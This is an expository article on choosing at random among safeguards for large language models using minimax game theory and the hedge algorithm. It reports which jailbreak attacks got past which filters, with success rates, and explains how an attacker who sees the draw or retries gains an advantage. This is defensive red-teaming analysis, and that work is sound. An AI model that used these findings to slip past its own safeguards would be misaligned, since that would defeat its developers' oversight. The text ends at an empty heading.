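# Randomising among AI safeguards with the hedge algorithm: what a near-minimax guarantee covers

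## The choice among safeguards as a two-player game

Developers put safeguards around large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to stop them from helping with serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon. People who want that help look for ways around the safeguards, and an attempt that gets harmful output past them is called a breach. A developer with several safeguards can pick one at random for each request, using probabilities that keep the expected loss low whichever attack is used. Game theorists have had a precise definition of the best probabilities since the 1920s. The hedge algorithm, which repeatedly takes weight away from options that do badly, finds probabilities close to the best.

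The choice is among safeguard policies, each of which is a complete way of handling a request. For example, a filter at one threshold is one policy, and the same filter at a stricter threshold is another. Input filters screen the user's request before it reaches the model, and output filters screen the answer before it reaches the user. A refusal prompt is a standing instruction to the model to turn down harmful requests. Monitors track the conversation, or the model's internal activity, while the model answers.

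If one policy stopped every attack, the developer would use it, but published tests have found safeguards that miss some attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested several safeguards on 100 harmful requests, in plain form and in two disguised forms. One input filter, which looks for improbable strings of text, blocked every request in one disguise but none in the other disguise or in plain form. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one class of attack that got past the input filter of an earlier Anthropic system and another that got past its output filter.

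Which of two safeguards works better sometimes depends on the attack. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured how often nine attacks succeeded against a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, behind various safeguards. An automated attack called LLM-Fuzzer never succeeded against Prompt Guard, a light classifier from Meta, but succeeded 36% of the time against GradientCuff, a detector that uses the model's own gradients. ActorAttack, which takes place over several turns of conversation, succeeded only 12% of the time against GradientCuff but 22.5% against Prompt Guard, about the same rate as with no safeguard. A developer who doesn't know which attack is coming therefore doesn't know which of the two safeguards should handle the next request.

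### The loss table

The first step is to write the options as a loss table, with a row for each safeguard policy and a column for each attack strategy. An attack strategy is a way of trying to get harmful output past the safeguards, which the attacker chooses before knowing which safeguard will handle the request. Each cell holds the developer's expected loss, from 0 to 1, when that policy meets that attack. For a developer who cares only about breaches, this loss is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a breach. A developer who also cares about false refusals (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks) has to include them in the same number.

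Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, set up a two-player game in this form. The row player picks a row, the column player picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the row player's loss. The game is zero-sum when the column player aims to make that loss as large as possible. Real attackers rarely have goals exactly opposed to the developer's. For example, someone seeking one particular recipe has no interest in the developer's other losses. This does the developer no harm, because a limit on the loss in every column holds whatever the attacker wants.

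Here is a table small enough to solve by hand. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Safeguard policy | Loss to attack 1 | Loss to attack 2 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A developer who must commit to one policy and wants to minimise the worst case should choose B, whose worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.7 for A. But this makes no use of A's strengths, and an attacker who knows that B is always in place will use attack 1 every time.

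Now let the developer choose at random. A mixture is a probability distribution over safeguard policies (game theorists call it a mixed strategy), and the draw is the policy that the mixture selects for a given request, session or user. Let p be the probability of drawing A, so that B has probability 1 − p. The expected losses are:

- against attack 1: 0.1p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.4p
- against attack 2: 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

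As p grows, the first expression falls and the second rises. The worst-case expected loss is the larger of the two, so it is lowest where they are equal. Setting 0.5 − 0.4p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives p = 1/3, where both expressions equal 0.367. By using A a third of the time and B the rest, the developer cuts the worst-case expected loss from 0.5 to 0.367 without improving either safeguard. Karlin and Peres (2015) teach this method as equalising payoffs in *Game Theory, Alive*.

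No other mixture does better. Suppose the attacker also randomises, using attack 1 five times in nine and attack 2 four times in nine. Policy A then loses (5 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.7)/9 = 0.367, and policy B loses (5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2)/9 = 0.367. Every mixture of the two policies therefore also loses 0.367 against this attacker.

### The minimax theorem

The number 0.367 is the value of the game: the smallest worst-case expected loss that any mixture can secure against the attacks in the table. That the developer's best guarantee and the attacker's best guarantee met at one number was no accident of the example. Write L(p, q) for the expected loss when the developer uses mixture p and the attacker uses mixture q. The minimax theorem states that, for every finite table,

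min over p of max over q of L(p, q) = max over q of min over p of L(p, q).

On the left, the developer commits to a mixture first and the attacker responds to it. On the right, the attacker commits first. Without randomisation, the side that moves second usually has an advantage. In the example, a developer who must choose a single policy first can limit the loss to 0.5. If the attacker must choose a single attack first, the developer answers attack 1 with A and attack 2 with B, and never loses more than 0.2. Allowing mixtures lowers the first figure and raises the second until the two are equal. According to the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the mathematician Émile Borel suspected that some games have no value even with randomisation, until John von Neumann proved the theorem in 1928.

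The theorem doesn't guarantee that mixing helps. Karlin and Peres begin their account of solving games with cases where it doesn't. One is domination, where one row is at least as good as another in every column, so the worse row can be discarded. Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements are an example. Their strongest safeguard, a separate language model trained to classify harmful text, held attack success to 3% on the harder disguise and to zero on the other two kinds of request. No other safeguard had a lower figure in any column, and most let through around 70% of requests in the harder disguise. A developer who cared only about breaches and had only that table to go on would use the classifier for everything. Mixing helps when each row is better than the other in some column, as with A and B.

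### Knowing the mixture and knowing the draw

The developer's guarantee comes from the left-hand side of the theorem, so it already assumes that the attacker has seen the mixture. In Freund and Schapire's description, the row player announces a mixed strategy and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. Leaking or even publishing the probabilities (A one third of the time, B two thirds) would not help an attacker, because attack 1 and attack 2 both yield 0.367.

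Randomising helps only if the attacker can't see the draw. An attacker who knows which policy is in place will use attack 2 against A and attack 1 against B, so the expected loss becomes 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.5, or 0.567. This is worse than the 0.5 the developer would get by publicly committing to B, because the developer sometimes uses the worse safeguard and the attacker knows when.

Game theorists have long understood mixing as a form of concealment, a view that Reny and Robson, in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, trace to von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In a zero-sum game, a player who mixes needs to conceal the draw. If the draw depends on something guessable, such as the last digit of an account number, an attacker can predict it even when the long-run frequencies are exactly right. An attacker who can retry can also learn a draw that stays the same between attempts.

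A partial leak does less damage. Suppose the attacker learns the draw in a fraction r of attempts and has to guess in the rest. The expected loss is then 0.367 + 0.2r, so in this example the mixture beats B alone, with its loss of 0.5, as long as r is under two thirds. With other numbers in the table, the margin could be much thinner.

### What epsilon-minimax means

If the table is small and its entries are known, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best mixture exactly. Freund and Schapire note that the table may be too large for this, or that the player may not know all of it. Both problems are likely with safeguards, because the columns are all the attacks that somebody might try. A developer may therefore settle for a mixture nearly as good as the best one.

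Statisticians already had a term for this. In 1950 Abraham Wald proposed ranking statistical procedures by their worst possible expected loss, and Thomas Ferguson's 1967 textbook defined what it means to come within a margin of the best. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, take up Ferguson's definition for a decision maker who picks at random from a finite menu of rules, each with a bounded loss. Their menu holds statistical procedures, and the unknown is a fact about the world. Put safeguard policies on the menu and let the unknown be the attack, and the definition reads as follows. Let L(p, j) be the expected loss of mixture p against attack strategy j, and let v be the value of the game:

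v = min over p of max over j of L(p, j).

A mixture p* is epsilon-minimax if

max over j of L(p*, j) ≤ v + ε.

The worst-case expected loss of p* is at most ε above the lowest that any mixture can achieve. In the example, with ε = 0.05, the worst case may be as high as 0.417, and any mixture that uses A with a probability between about 21% and 43% meets this limit. An even split has a worst case of 0.45, which is slightly too high. A guarantee with a large ε can be loose. With ε = 0.14, for example, using B alone would pass, because its worst case is 0.133 above the value of the game.

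The margin ε is added to the value and doesn't scale with it. An ε of 0.05 matters little when the value is 0.4, but when the value is 0.01 it allows a worst case of 0.06, six times the best achievable. A developer guarding against catastrophic misuse would need a far smaller ε.

Epsilon measures the distance from the value of the game, and that value can be far from zero. If every loss in the example is a breach, the exact minimax mixture (ε = 0) is still breached in about 367 of 1,000 attempts. The guarantee also applies only to the average over draws, not to any single draw. *MAGIC* (2026), a paper on attacker and defender models that develop against each other, raises this objection to an earlier zero-sum account of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It argues that safety in expectation allows individual unsafe responses as long as safe ones offset them. The objection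 is fair wherever one breach could do irreversible damage, and reducing ε does not address it.

The results of Wang and colleagues show how high the value can be. Read as a loss table, their figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct give 13 safeguard settings against nine attacks. One column dwarfs the rest: X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, succeeded between 64% and 97% of the time depending on the safeguard. GradientCuff had the 64%, and no other attack did as well against it. A cell like this, the lowest in its column and the highest in its row, is a saddle point, and where there is one it gives the value of the game. So the value here is 0.64. No mixture can lower it, and the minimax choice is to use GradientCuff every time and lose to X-Teaming in nearly two attempts out of three. (X-Teaming adapts to the safeguard it meets, so its column doesn't consist of fixed inputs, and the figure might change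 if the system made a fresh draw in the middle of a conversation.)

A developer might reasonably object to that choice. GuardReasoner, a safeguard that reasons step by step before it judges a request, allowed the lowest average success rate for the nine attacks, 13.5% against GradientCuff's 14.8%, but X-Teaming beat it 92% of the time. The average is the better guide if attackers spread themselves evenly over the nine attacks. If they look for whatever works, most of them will end up using X-Teaming, against which GradientCuff is clearly better, though still poor. Freund and Schapire point out more generally that an opponent who isn't truly adversarial may allow losses well below the value of the game, but a player who prepares only for the worst won't exploit this.

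## The hedge update and its convergence bound

A line of algebra was enough to solve the example with two safeguard policies and two attacks, but more policies and an open-ended list of attacks require another method. The hedge algorithm requires only a worst-case search, which takes a mixture of policies and finds the attack with the greatest expected loss against it, so there is no need for the whole loss table.

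### The steps of the algorithm

The developer runs hedge as a calculation before any real request arrives, although the same update can also run on live traffic. There are two settings to choose: the number of rounds T, and the step size η (eta), a small positive number that controls how far one round can change the weights. In the version that Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use, the steps are:

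1. Give every safeguard policy a weight of 1.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The results are the probabilities in this round's mixture.
3. Search for the attack that causes the greatest expected loss against this mixture.
4. Record the loss of every policy against that attack, including policies that now have little weight.
5. Multiply each policy's weight by exp(−η × its loss).
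6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until T rounds have passed.
7. Output the average of the T mixtures.

A loss of 0 leaves a policy's weight unchanged, while a loss of 1 reduces it by about 5% in that round when η = 0.05. The weight of a policy that keeps doing badly therefore shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so the policy can recover if a different attack becomes the worst one.

In the example from the previous section, policy A loses 0.1 to attack 1 and 0.7 to attack 2, while policy B loses 0.5 and 0.2. The first mixture is an even split, which has an expected loss of 0.3 against attack 1 and 0.45 against attack 2, so the search returns attack 2. With η = 0.05, A's weight falls to 0.966 and B's to 0.990, so the probability of A falls from 0.5 to 0.494.

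Attack 2 stays the worst for 28 rounds, by which time the probability of A is 0.332, just under the ideal one third. Attack 1 then becomes the worst, and the probability rises again. After that, the run repeats every nine rounds, with the probability of A moving between 0.328 and 0.337. In each cycle the search returns attack 1 five times and attack 2 four times, matching the proportions in the attacker's best mixture exactly. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that the frequencies of the attacks found in step 3 form a near-optimal mixture for the attacker, so the developer also learns which attacks matter most.

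### The regret bound

Regret is the mixture's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single policy in hindsight, against the same sequence of attacks. The proof that hedge keeps regret small tracks the total weight of all the policies, which shrinks whenever the mixture suffers a loss. But the total is always at least the weight of the best policy, which shrinks only as fast as that policy's own losses accumulate. So the mixture can't lose much more than the best policy.

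To make this exact, let there be n policies with losses between 0 and 1. Write ℓ(i, t) for the loss of policy i in round t, L(t) for the expected loss of the mixture in round t, and W(t) for the total weight at the start of round t, so that W(1) = n. For any x ≥ 0, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. Applying this to each policy with x = η × ℓ(i, t), adding up, and using the fact that no squared loss exceeds 1 gives

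W(t+1) ≤ W(t) × (1 − ηL(t) + η²/2) ≤ W(t) × exp(−ηL(t) + η²/2).

The last step uses 1 + y ≤ exp(y), which holds for every y. Multiplying these inequalities together over T rounds gives an upper limit on the final weight:

W(T+1) ≤ n × exp(−η × [L(1) + … + L(T)] + η²T/2).

The lower limit is simpler. The final total is at least the final weight of any one policy k, which is exp(−η × total loss of k). Putting the two limits together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

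[L(1) + … + L(T)] − total loss of k ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2.

This holds for every policy k, including the best one, so the right-hand side bounds the regret. The term (ln n)/η accounts for starting without knowing which policy is best, and ηT/2 accounts for reacting too strongly to each attack. A larger step size η reduces the first term and increases the second.

The proof assumes nothing about where the attacks come from. Arora, Hazan and Kale point out in their survey of such algorithms, *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, that the bound holds even against an adversary who knows the current mixture before choosing an attack. The next part of the argument depends on this, because the worst-case search chooses its attack with knowledge of the current mixture.

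### From regret to a near-minimax mixture

Three steps connect regret, which compares the developer with a single policy, to an epsilon-minimax guarantee, which compares the developer with the best mixture. Let p̄ be the average of the T mixtures and v the value of the game.

Any attack's expected loss against p̄ is the average of its expected losses against the T separate mixtures. In each round t, the search returned the attack with the greatest expected loss, L(t), so no attack's expected loss against that round's mixture exceeds L(t). The worst-case loss of p̄ is therefore at most the average of L(1), …, L(T).

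By the regret bound, that average exceeds the average loss of the best single policy by at most (ln n)/(ηT) + η/2.

Finally, the best single policy has an average loss of at most v. The minimax mixture loses at most v to every attack, so it loses at most v on average to the attacks that the search found. Its loss is itself a weighted average of the losses of single policies, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. In symbols:

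max over j of L(p̄, j) ≤ v + (ln n)/(ηT) + η/2.

Setting η = ε makes the last term ε/2. The middle term falls to ε/2 once T reaches 2 ln(n)/ε², and p̄ is then ε-minimax.

Freund and Schapire noticed in 1996 that almost the same argument proves von Neumann's minimax theorem. The average loss of the best single policy is what the developer would lose by responding optimally to a known mixture of attacks, so it can't exceed the value when the attacker commits first. The value when the developer commits first is therefore at most ε higher. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the two values are equal.

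### How many rounds are enough

Freund and Schapire state their guarantee for a fixed number of rounds. With a suitable step size, the worst-case loss of the average mixture exceeds v by at most

√(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues start from the ε that the user wants. If there are I policies and no loss exceeds M, the user sets η = ε/M² and runs the algorithm for

T = ⌈2M² ln(I)/ε²⌉

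rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Losses in the table run from 0 to 1, so M = 1. These are the resulting numbers of rounds:

| Safeguard policies | Rounds for ε = 0.05 | Rounds for ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 555 | 13,863 |
| 8 | 1,664 | 41,589 |
| 64 | 3,328 | 83,178 |

Going from 8 policies to 64 only doubles the number of rounds, but increasing precision by making ε one fifth as large takes 25 times as many. The formula doesn't include the number of attacks, so the guarantee is the same for ten attacks or infinitely many, as long as the search can find the worst one.

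The older formula gives nearly the same number of rounds, 1,746 for eight policies and ε = 0.05. Georgia Tech's lecture notes *Zero-Sum Games, Minimax, and the Perceptron* (2026) use a sharper inequality to get a regret bound of √((T/2) ln N) for N options, half the main term in Freund and Schapire's bound. With a step size four times as large, a quarter of the rounds are therefore enough, or 416 in the same example.

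A developer can save more rounds when the value of the game is small, which is also when ε needs to be small. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1995) gives a bound that shrinks with the loss of the best option. Suppose one of eight policies already limits the worst-case loss to 0.02. The value is then at most 0.02, and with a step size of about 0.35, this bound guarantees ε = 0.01 after 1,212 rounds, compared with 41,589 under the general formula. A developer working on rare but severe harms would therefore do better to use the 1995 bound.

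Thousands of rounds take a moment if each search is a lookup in a stored table, but they could be impractical if each search requires new red-teaming. A developer who can run only 200 searches can solve the formula for ε instead. With eight policies, the 2025 version guarantees ε = 0.144, and the lecture notes' bound guarantees 0.072.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues ran into the same constraint when they used hedge to choose where to hold a policy experiment in Bangladesh. Their menu had only three options, but the time per round rose from 0.35 to 1.33 seconds as the number of places affected by the policy grew from 1 to 38, and the longest run took 2,310 seconds. They say the search took most of each round. They also describe a version that uses unbiased estimates in the update when exact losses take a lot of computation. Its guarantee holds on average over possible runs.

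The bound is conservative. After the full 555 rounds with η = 0.05, the average mixture in the running example has a worst-case loss of 0.369, 0.002 above the value, while the theorem allows a gap of 0.05. The 2025 paper has similar results for two statistical problems with known solutions. With an allowed gap of 0.1, hedge estimated one value as 1.0033 when it was 1, and the other as 0.9377 when it was 0.9375.

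### Why the output is an average

In the running example, including the early mixtures in the average makes the answer worse for a while, because the algorithm produced them before it had learned much. The current mixture comes within 0.05 of the value after about a dozen rounds, but the average takes 23.

The mixtures are averaged because the proof limits only the sum of the losses over all rounds, so any particular round, including the last, could have been bad. The limit on the sum also applies to the average mixture because expected loss is linear in the probabilities.

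Arora and colleagues mention that the mixture from the round with the smallest worst-case loss is an equally safe output. The same bound applies because the smallest of a set of numbers can't exceed their average. The search already returns the worst-case loss in every round, so the developer only has to keep a record. This choice is better in the running example, where the 36th mixture uses A with probability 0.333 and has a worst-case loss of 0.3668, almost exactly the value.

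With a fixed step size, the last mixture repeats a nine-round cycle forever, even in this tiny example. The cycle is narrow, so it does little harm. Failures can be more serious when both players are learning. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reports that multiplicative weights, the family of methods that includes hedge, converges only on average, and that researchers have shown that the last mixtures of several variants fail to converge. The average of one popular variant, the optimistic version, converges faster than that of plain hedge, but *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports that this variant's last mixture can take arbitrarily long to become good. A worst-case search is a different sort of opponent from a second learner, so these failures needn't carry over. But a developer who wants the guarantee should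 deploy the average or the best recorded mixture.

### Stopping early

The round counts above allow for the hardest table that fits the assumptions. Most tables are easier, and Aradillas Fernández and colleagues give a way to detect this during the run. The developer tracks upper and lower bounds on the value of the game and stops when they differ by at most ε.

The upper limit is the worst-case loss of the average mixture so far, which the value can't exceed by definition. The lower limit is the lowest average loss of any policy against all the attacks found so far. An attacker who used those attacks in the same proportions would cause at least that much loss against every policy, and hence every mixture.

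In the running example, the upper limit after 28 rounds is 0.409. The lower limit is 0.2, because the search has so far returned only attack 2, to which B loses 0.2. The average mixture is already within 0.05 of the value, but the developer can't know this yet. The lower limit rises as the search starts to return attack 1. After 116 rounds the limits are 0.377 and 0.327, and the gap is just under 0.05. The developer can then stop with a guarantee that the average mixture is within 0.05 of the value, instead of running the 555 rounds the formula required.

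Computing the upper limit takes one more search each time, against the average mixture. The developer can avoid this extra search by instead using the average of the worst-case losses already found. This average is never lower than the exact figure, so it is safe to use, and in the example it delays stopping by one round. Both methods depend on the search finding the worst attack. If it misses one, the upper limit may be too low, and the developer may stop with a mixture whose worst-case loss is higher than that limit.

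### From fictitious play to hedge

The idea of solving a game by playing it repeatedly dates from 1951, when George Brown proposed fictitious play. In each round, each player looks at how often the opponent has used each option and plays the single best reply to those frequencies. Julia Robinson proved that year that the frequencies approach the optimal strategies. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error after t rounds shrinks like 1/√t, the same rate as hedge's guarantee.

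Karlin was wrong. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with ten options per player in which the error shrinks only like 1/t^(1/3), whichever rule the players use to break ties. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed a game for every whole number k from 2 upwards in which the error shrinks like 1/t^(1/k), so there is no limit to how slow the convergence can be. In their game for k = 8, which has 76 options per player, halving the error eventually takes 256 times as many rounds, whereas halving hedge's bound takes four times as many in any game. These are specially built tables, and experiments had long seemed to support Karlin, so fictitious play might work well enough on a real table of safeguards, but it has no useful guarantee.

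Hedge gives more weight to options with better records but keeps some weight on the rest, whereas fictitious play puts all its weight on the option with the best record, even if the lead is tiny. Arora and colleagues call hedge a soft version of fictitious play.

The soft weights came from machine learning. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm predicts yes-or-no events by combining the advice of several experts, and it cuts an expert's weight after each mistake. If it always follows the weighted majority, it may make about twice as many mistakes as the best expert. Picking an expert at random instead, with probabilities proportional to the weights, removes the factor of two from the expected number of mistakes.

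Freund and Schapire's 1995 paper extended the method from yes-or-no mistakes to any bounded loss and named it Hedge. Their example was a gambler who divides his stake among friends according to how well each has been betting. The 1996 paper applied Hedge to zero-sum games, and a journal article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, followed in 1999. Freund and Schapire report that the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had independently proposed an equivalent algorithm, and that James Hannan had found one with similar properties in the 1950s, though his required knowing the whole table in advance.

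In 2025, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues applied the existing hedge update to statistical decision problems, which they believe nobody had done before. Their paper is useful for safeguards because it covers a finite set of policies and an unlimited set of possible conditions, and gives explicit instructions for choosing the step size and the number of rounds.

### Known limits and faster methods

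Arora and colleagues prove, using random tables with entries of +1 and −1, that an algorithm seeing the attacks one at a time can need a number of rounds proportional to (ln n)/ε². Better analysis of the regret bound could therefore reduce the constant, as the lecture notes' bound does, but couldn't remove the dependence on ε or on the number of options.

That result concerns regret, and a developer solving a game in advance could use a different kind of algorithm. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues therefore cite a lower bound for the broader class of deterministic step-by-step methods whose only information about the problem is the worst-case losses and each policy's loss against the worst attack. Such a method needs on the order of M²/ε² or I searches, whichever is smaller. They conclude that hedge is optimal up to a factor of ln(I) if ε is at least M/√I.

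A short list of safeguards won't meet this condition, which requires at least 400 policies when M = 1 and ε = 0.05, and at least 10,000 when M = 1 and ε = 0.01. For eight policies, the lower bound is only on the order of eight searches, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that needs far fewer than 1,664 rounds.

Developers who have the whole table can use faster methods. In *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products*, Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2025) count how many times an algorithm has to query the table. One query gives the expected loss of every policy against a chosen mixture of attacks, and of a chosen mixture of policies against every attack. Multiplicative weights needs about 1/ε² queries, and a 2004 method called mirror prox needs about 1/ε. Karmarkar and colleagues reduce this to about 1/ε^(8/9), while the best known lower bound for deterministic methods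 is about 1/ε^(2/5). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, these come to 10,000, 100, 60 and 6 queries. But each query requires a full list of attacks, which a developer who relies on a search for new attacks doesn't have.

### When linear programming is simpler

For a small table with known entries, hedge gives no better answer than linear programming, and usually a slightly worse one. The linear program has one unknown for each policy's probability and one more, z, for the worst-case loss. It minimises z subject to these conditions:

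- for every attack j, the expected loss L(p, j) is at most z
- the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1.

The solution is an exact minimax mixture, and finding it doesn't require choosing ε or a step size. The measurements by Wang and colleagues in the previous section form a table of 13 safeguard settings and nine attacks, which an ordinary solver handles in a fraction of a second. Hedge would need up to 2,052 rounds to guarantee ε = 0.05 on the same table, and its mixture might still put weight on settings that the exact solution never uses.

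A developer who only wants the best single policy has an even simpler option, which is to find the worst case of each policy and compare them. This takes one search per policy, so eight policies take eight searches. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues remark that hedge can need fewer searches when the menu is very long. By their formula, the break-even point with M = 1 and ε = 0.05 is about 7,100 policies, which few developers will reach.

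Linear programming gets harder as the table grows, because every attack adds a condition. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues say the computation needed by the fastest general solver grows slightly faster than the square of the number of rows plus columns. If the set of attacks is too large to list, the developer can't write down the linear program. Hedge's main advantage is that it needs only the attacks that the search returns, at most one per round.

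*Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) shows that the ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for linear programs, can also work from a worst-case search alone. The paper presents a multiplicative-weights method as well. Hedge is much easier to program, and the developer can tell from its running limits how good the current mixture is. But a developer whose red team has already tested eight safeguards against fifty attacks, and who cannot search for more, should give the table of results to a linear-programming solver.

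## Building the loss table from red-team tests

Linear programming and hedge both start from a table of measured losses. To fill it in, a red team runs each attack against each safeguard policy and counts the breaches. The guarantee then applies to these measured losses, which may not capture what the developer cares about.

### What counts as a loss

If the loss is just the breach rate, a policy of refusing every request has a loss of 0 in every column. That makes it the minimax choice, with a game value of 0, even though a system that refuses everything is useless as a product.

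The usual remedy is to charge for false refusals. Let b(i, j) be the chance that attack j breaches policy i, and let f(i) be the share of harmless requests that policy i refuses. The total loss is

b(i, j) + c × f(i),

where c sets the price of false refusals. Dividing every total by 1 + c brings the table back to the range from 0 to 1.

The charge doesn't depend on j, because harmless users send the same requests whatever the attacker is planning. For a mixture p, the expected total loss against attack j is b(p, j) + c × f(p), so the attack that causes the greatest total loss is still the one that causes the most breaches. The developer can therefore keep searching for the worst case using breaches alone, and add the charge when updating the weights. The minimax theorem and the hedge bound hold for any table with entries between 0 and 1, including this one.

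Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, use the same structure for a defender who has to tell attackers from normal users. Their attacker doesn't care about false alarms, so the game isn't zero-sum, but they show that it is strategically equivalent to one that is. (Their full model fits jailbreaks less well, because their attacker keeps the reward even when caught, whereas a blocked jailbreak yields nothing. The argument about the charge doesn't rely on this.)

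Their payoffs also suggest how to set c. If a share s of requests are attacks, and one false refusal is k times as bad as one breach, then c = k(1 − s)/s. For example, if one request in 10,000 is an attack and a breach is as bad as 100,000 false refusals, c is about 0.1.

Here is the running example again, with every loss treated as a breach, made-up rates of false refusal, and c = 0.5. The totals are not yet scaled.

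| Safeguard policy | Breaches, attack 1 | Breaches, attack 2 | False refusals | Worst-case total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A one third, B two thirds | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.04 | 0.387 |

The mixture of A and B beats refusing everything, which in turn beats either safeguard alone. If c falls below about 0.38, refusing everything beats the mixture too. At c = 0.1, refusing everything has a total loss of 0.1 and the mixture has 0.371, so the minimax choice is to refuse everything. This may well be the right answer for a narrow topic where breaches are catastrophic and the safeguards are this leaky. Refusing everything has the same total in every column, so adding some of it to a mixture gives a weighted average of the two totals. The best mixture therefore uses it always or never, unless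 the two totals are equal.

A small total doesn't by itself mean few breaches. The 0.387 above comes from a breach rate of 36.7% and a charge of 0.02, but it could also come from a breach rate of 38.7% and no false refusals. To recover the worst-case breach rate, the developer undoes the scaling and subtracts c × f(p). The epsilon-minimax guarantee also becomes weaker for breaches. No mixture with the same or a lower false refusal rate can reduce the worst-case breach rate by more than (1 + c)ε, but mixtures with more false refusals might have far fewer breaches.

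Developers who find c hard to choose can cap f(p) instead. They would minimise the worst-case breach rate subject to f(p) staying below, say, 1%, which adds one condition to the linear program described in the previous section. Hedge as described there needs a value of c, so its user would have to try several values and see which mixtures meet the cap. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) uses a similar cap when picking among candidate answers to a question, one of which is a safe but uninformative fallback. Its linear program maximises expected helpfulness while limiting the expected extra risk over that fallback.

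Either way, f(i) should be measured on ordinary traffic. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), a large comparison of attacks and defences, measured false refusals on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of requests close to the safety boundary. The heavier combinations of safeguards refused about 8% of these prompts. Most real requests are nowhere near the boundary, so 8% would probably be too high a value for f(i), perhaps by a lot.

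The breach rate in each cell should be the attack success rate of the whole system. Wang and colleagues distinguish the attack success rate from the share of attempts that a guardrail lets through. An attempt can pass the guardrail and still fail because the model itself refuses.

### One attack against every safeguard

The attacker commits before the draw, so each column has to record how one attack strategy does against every safeguard. But a good red team given a day with safeguard A and another with safeguard B tends to find the best attack on each and report both results under one method's name.

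In the running example, such a team would report a loss of 0.7 for A, from attack 2, and 0.5 for B, from attack 1. If those losses were the table's only column, the developer should always use B, at a loss of 0.5. But that column describes an attacker who can see which safeguard was drawn. When the attacker can't see the draw, the mixture has an expected loss of 0.367 against either attack.

The same thing happens in any table built like this. Let m(i) be the worst loss that the team can cause against policy i. A mixture's expected loss is the weighted average of the m(i), which can't be lower than the smallest of them, so mixing never helps. Such a table is at least conservative, because no fixed attack from the same search can cause a loss greater than m(i) against policy i. But it overstates the loss from an attacker who can't see the draw, and a developer who used it to decide whether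 to randomise would always decide not to.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates direct attacks, which are built on the system under test, from transfer attacks, which are built on another model and then used against that system. A transfer attack that stays the same for every safeguard is already a valid column in the loss table. A direct attack has a different version for each safeguard it is tuned against, so the team runs each version unchanged against all the other safeguards as well. With eight safeguards, one attack method yields eight columns.

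An attack that reacts to the system's replies can still be a column in the table, because its rule for reacting can be fixed in advance even if its messages aren't. If the system draws one safeguard for a whole conversation, the team can run the rule against each safeguard in turn and record the results. If the system draws again for each message, those results no longer describe what the attacker will face, and the team has to run the attack against the mixture itself.

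### How many tries a cell allows

"Attack success rate" can mean several things, and Luo and Han set out three definitions in common use:

- The average rate is the share of all attempts that succeed.
- The top-N rate is the share of harmful goals for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.
- The ensemble rate is the share of harmful goals for which at least one of several variants of the attack succeeds.

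Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests to Vicuna, an open model from 2023, with no attack and no safeguard. About 33% of attempts succeeded, but with 80 attempts for each goal, 98% of goals succeeded at least once. Their own measure combines the top-N and ensemble rates under a fixed query budget, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repeats of each.

Mixing the definitions can make one attack rank above another even when neither is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first was scored on the best of 392 responses per goal, and the second on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. They also found that repeating plain harmful requests 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up, succeeded on 83% of goals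 against Llama 2. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 attacks scored 88% on that model.

A loss table has to define attack success in a way that matches how long each draw lasts. Attack 2 breaches A 70% of the time and B 20% of the time. Suppose an attacker gets five independent tries against a mixture of one-third A and two-thirds B. If the draw stays fixed for all five, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.78, the weighted average of the two top-5 rates. If the system draws again for each try, the probability is 0.90. A table of top-N rates would therefore make a system that redraws often look safer than it is.

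### How errors in the cells carry over

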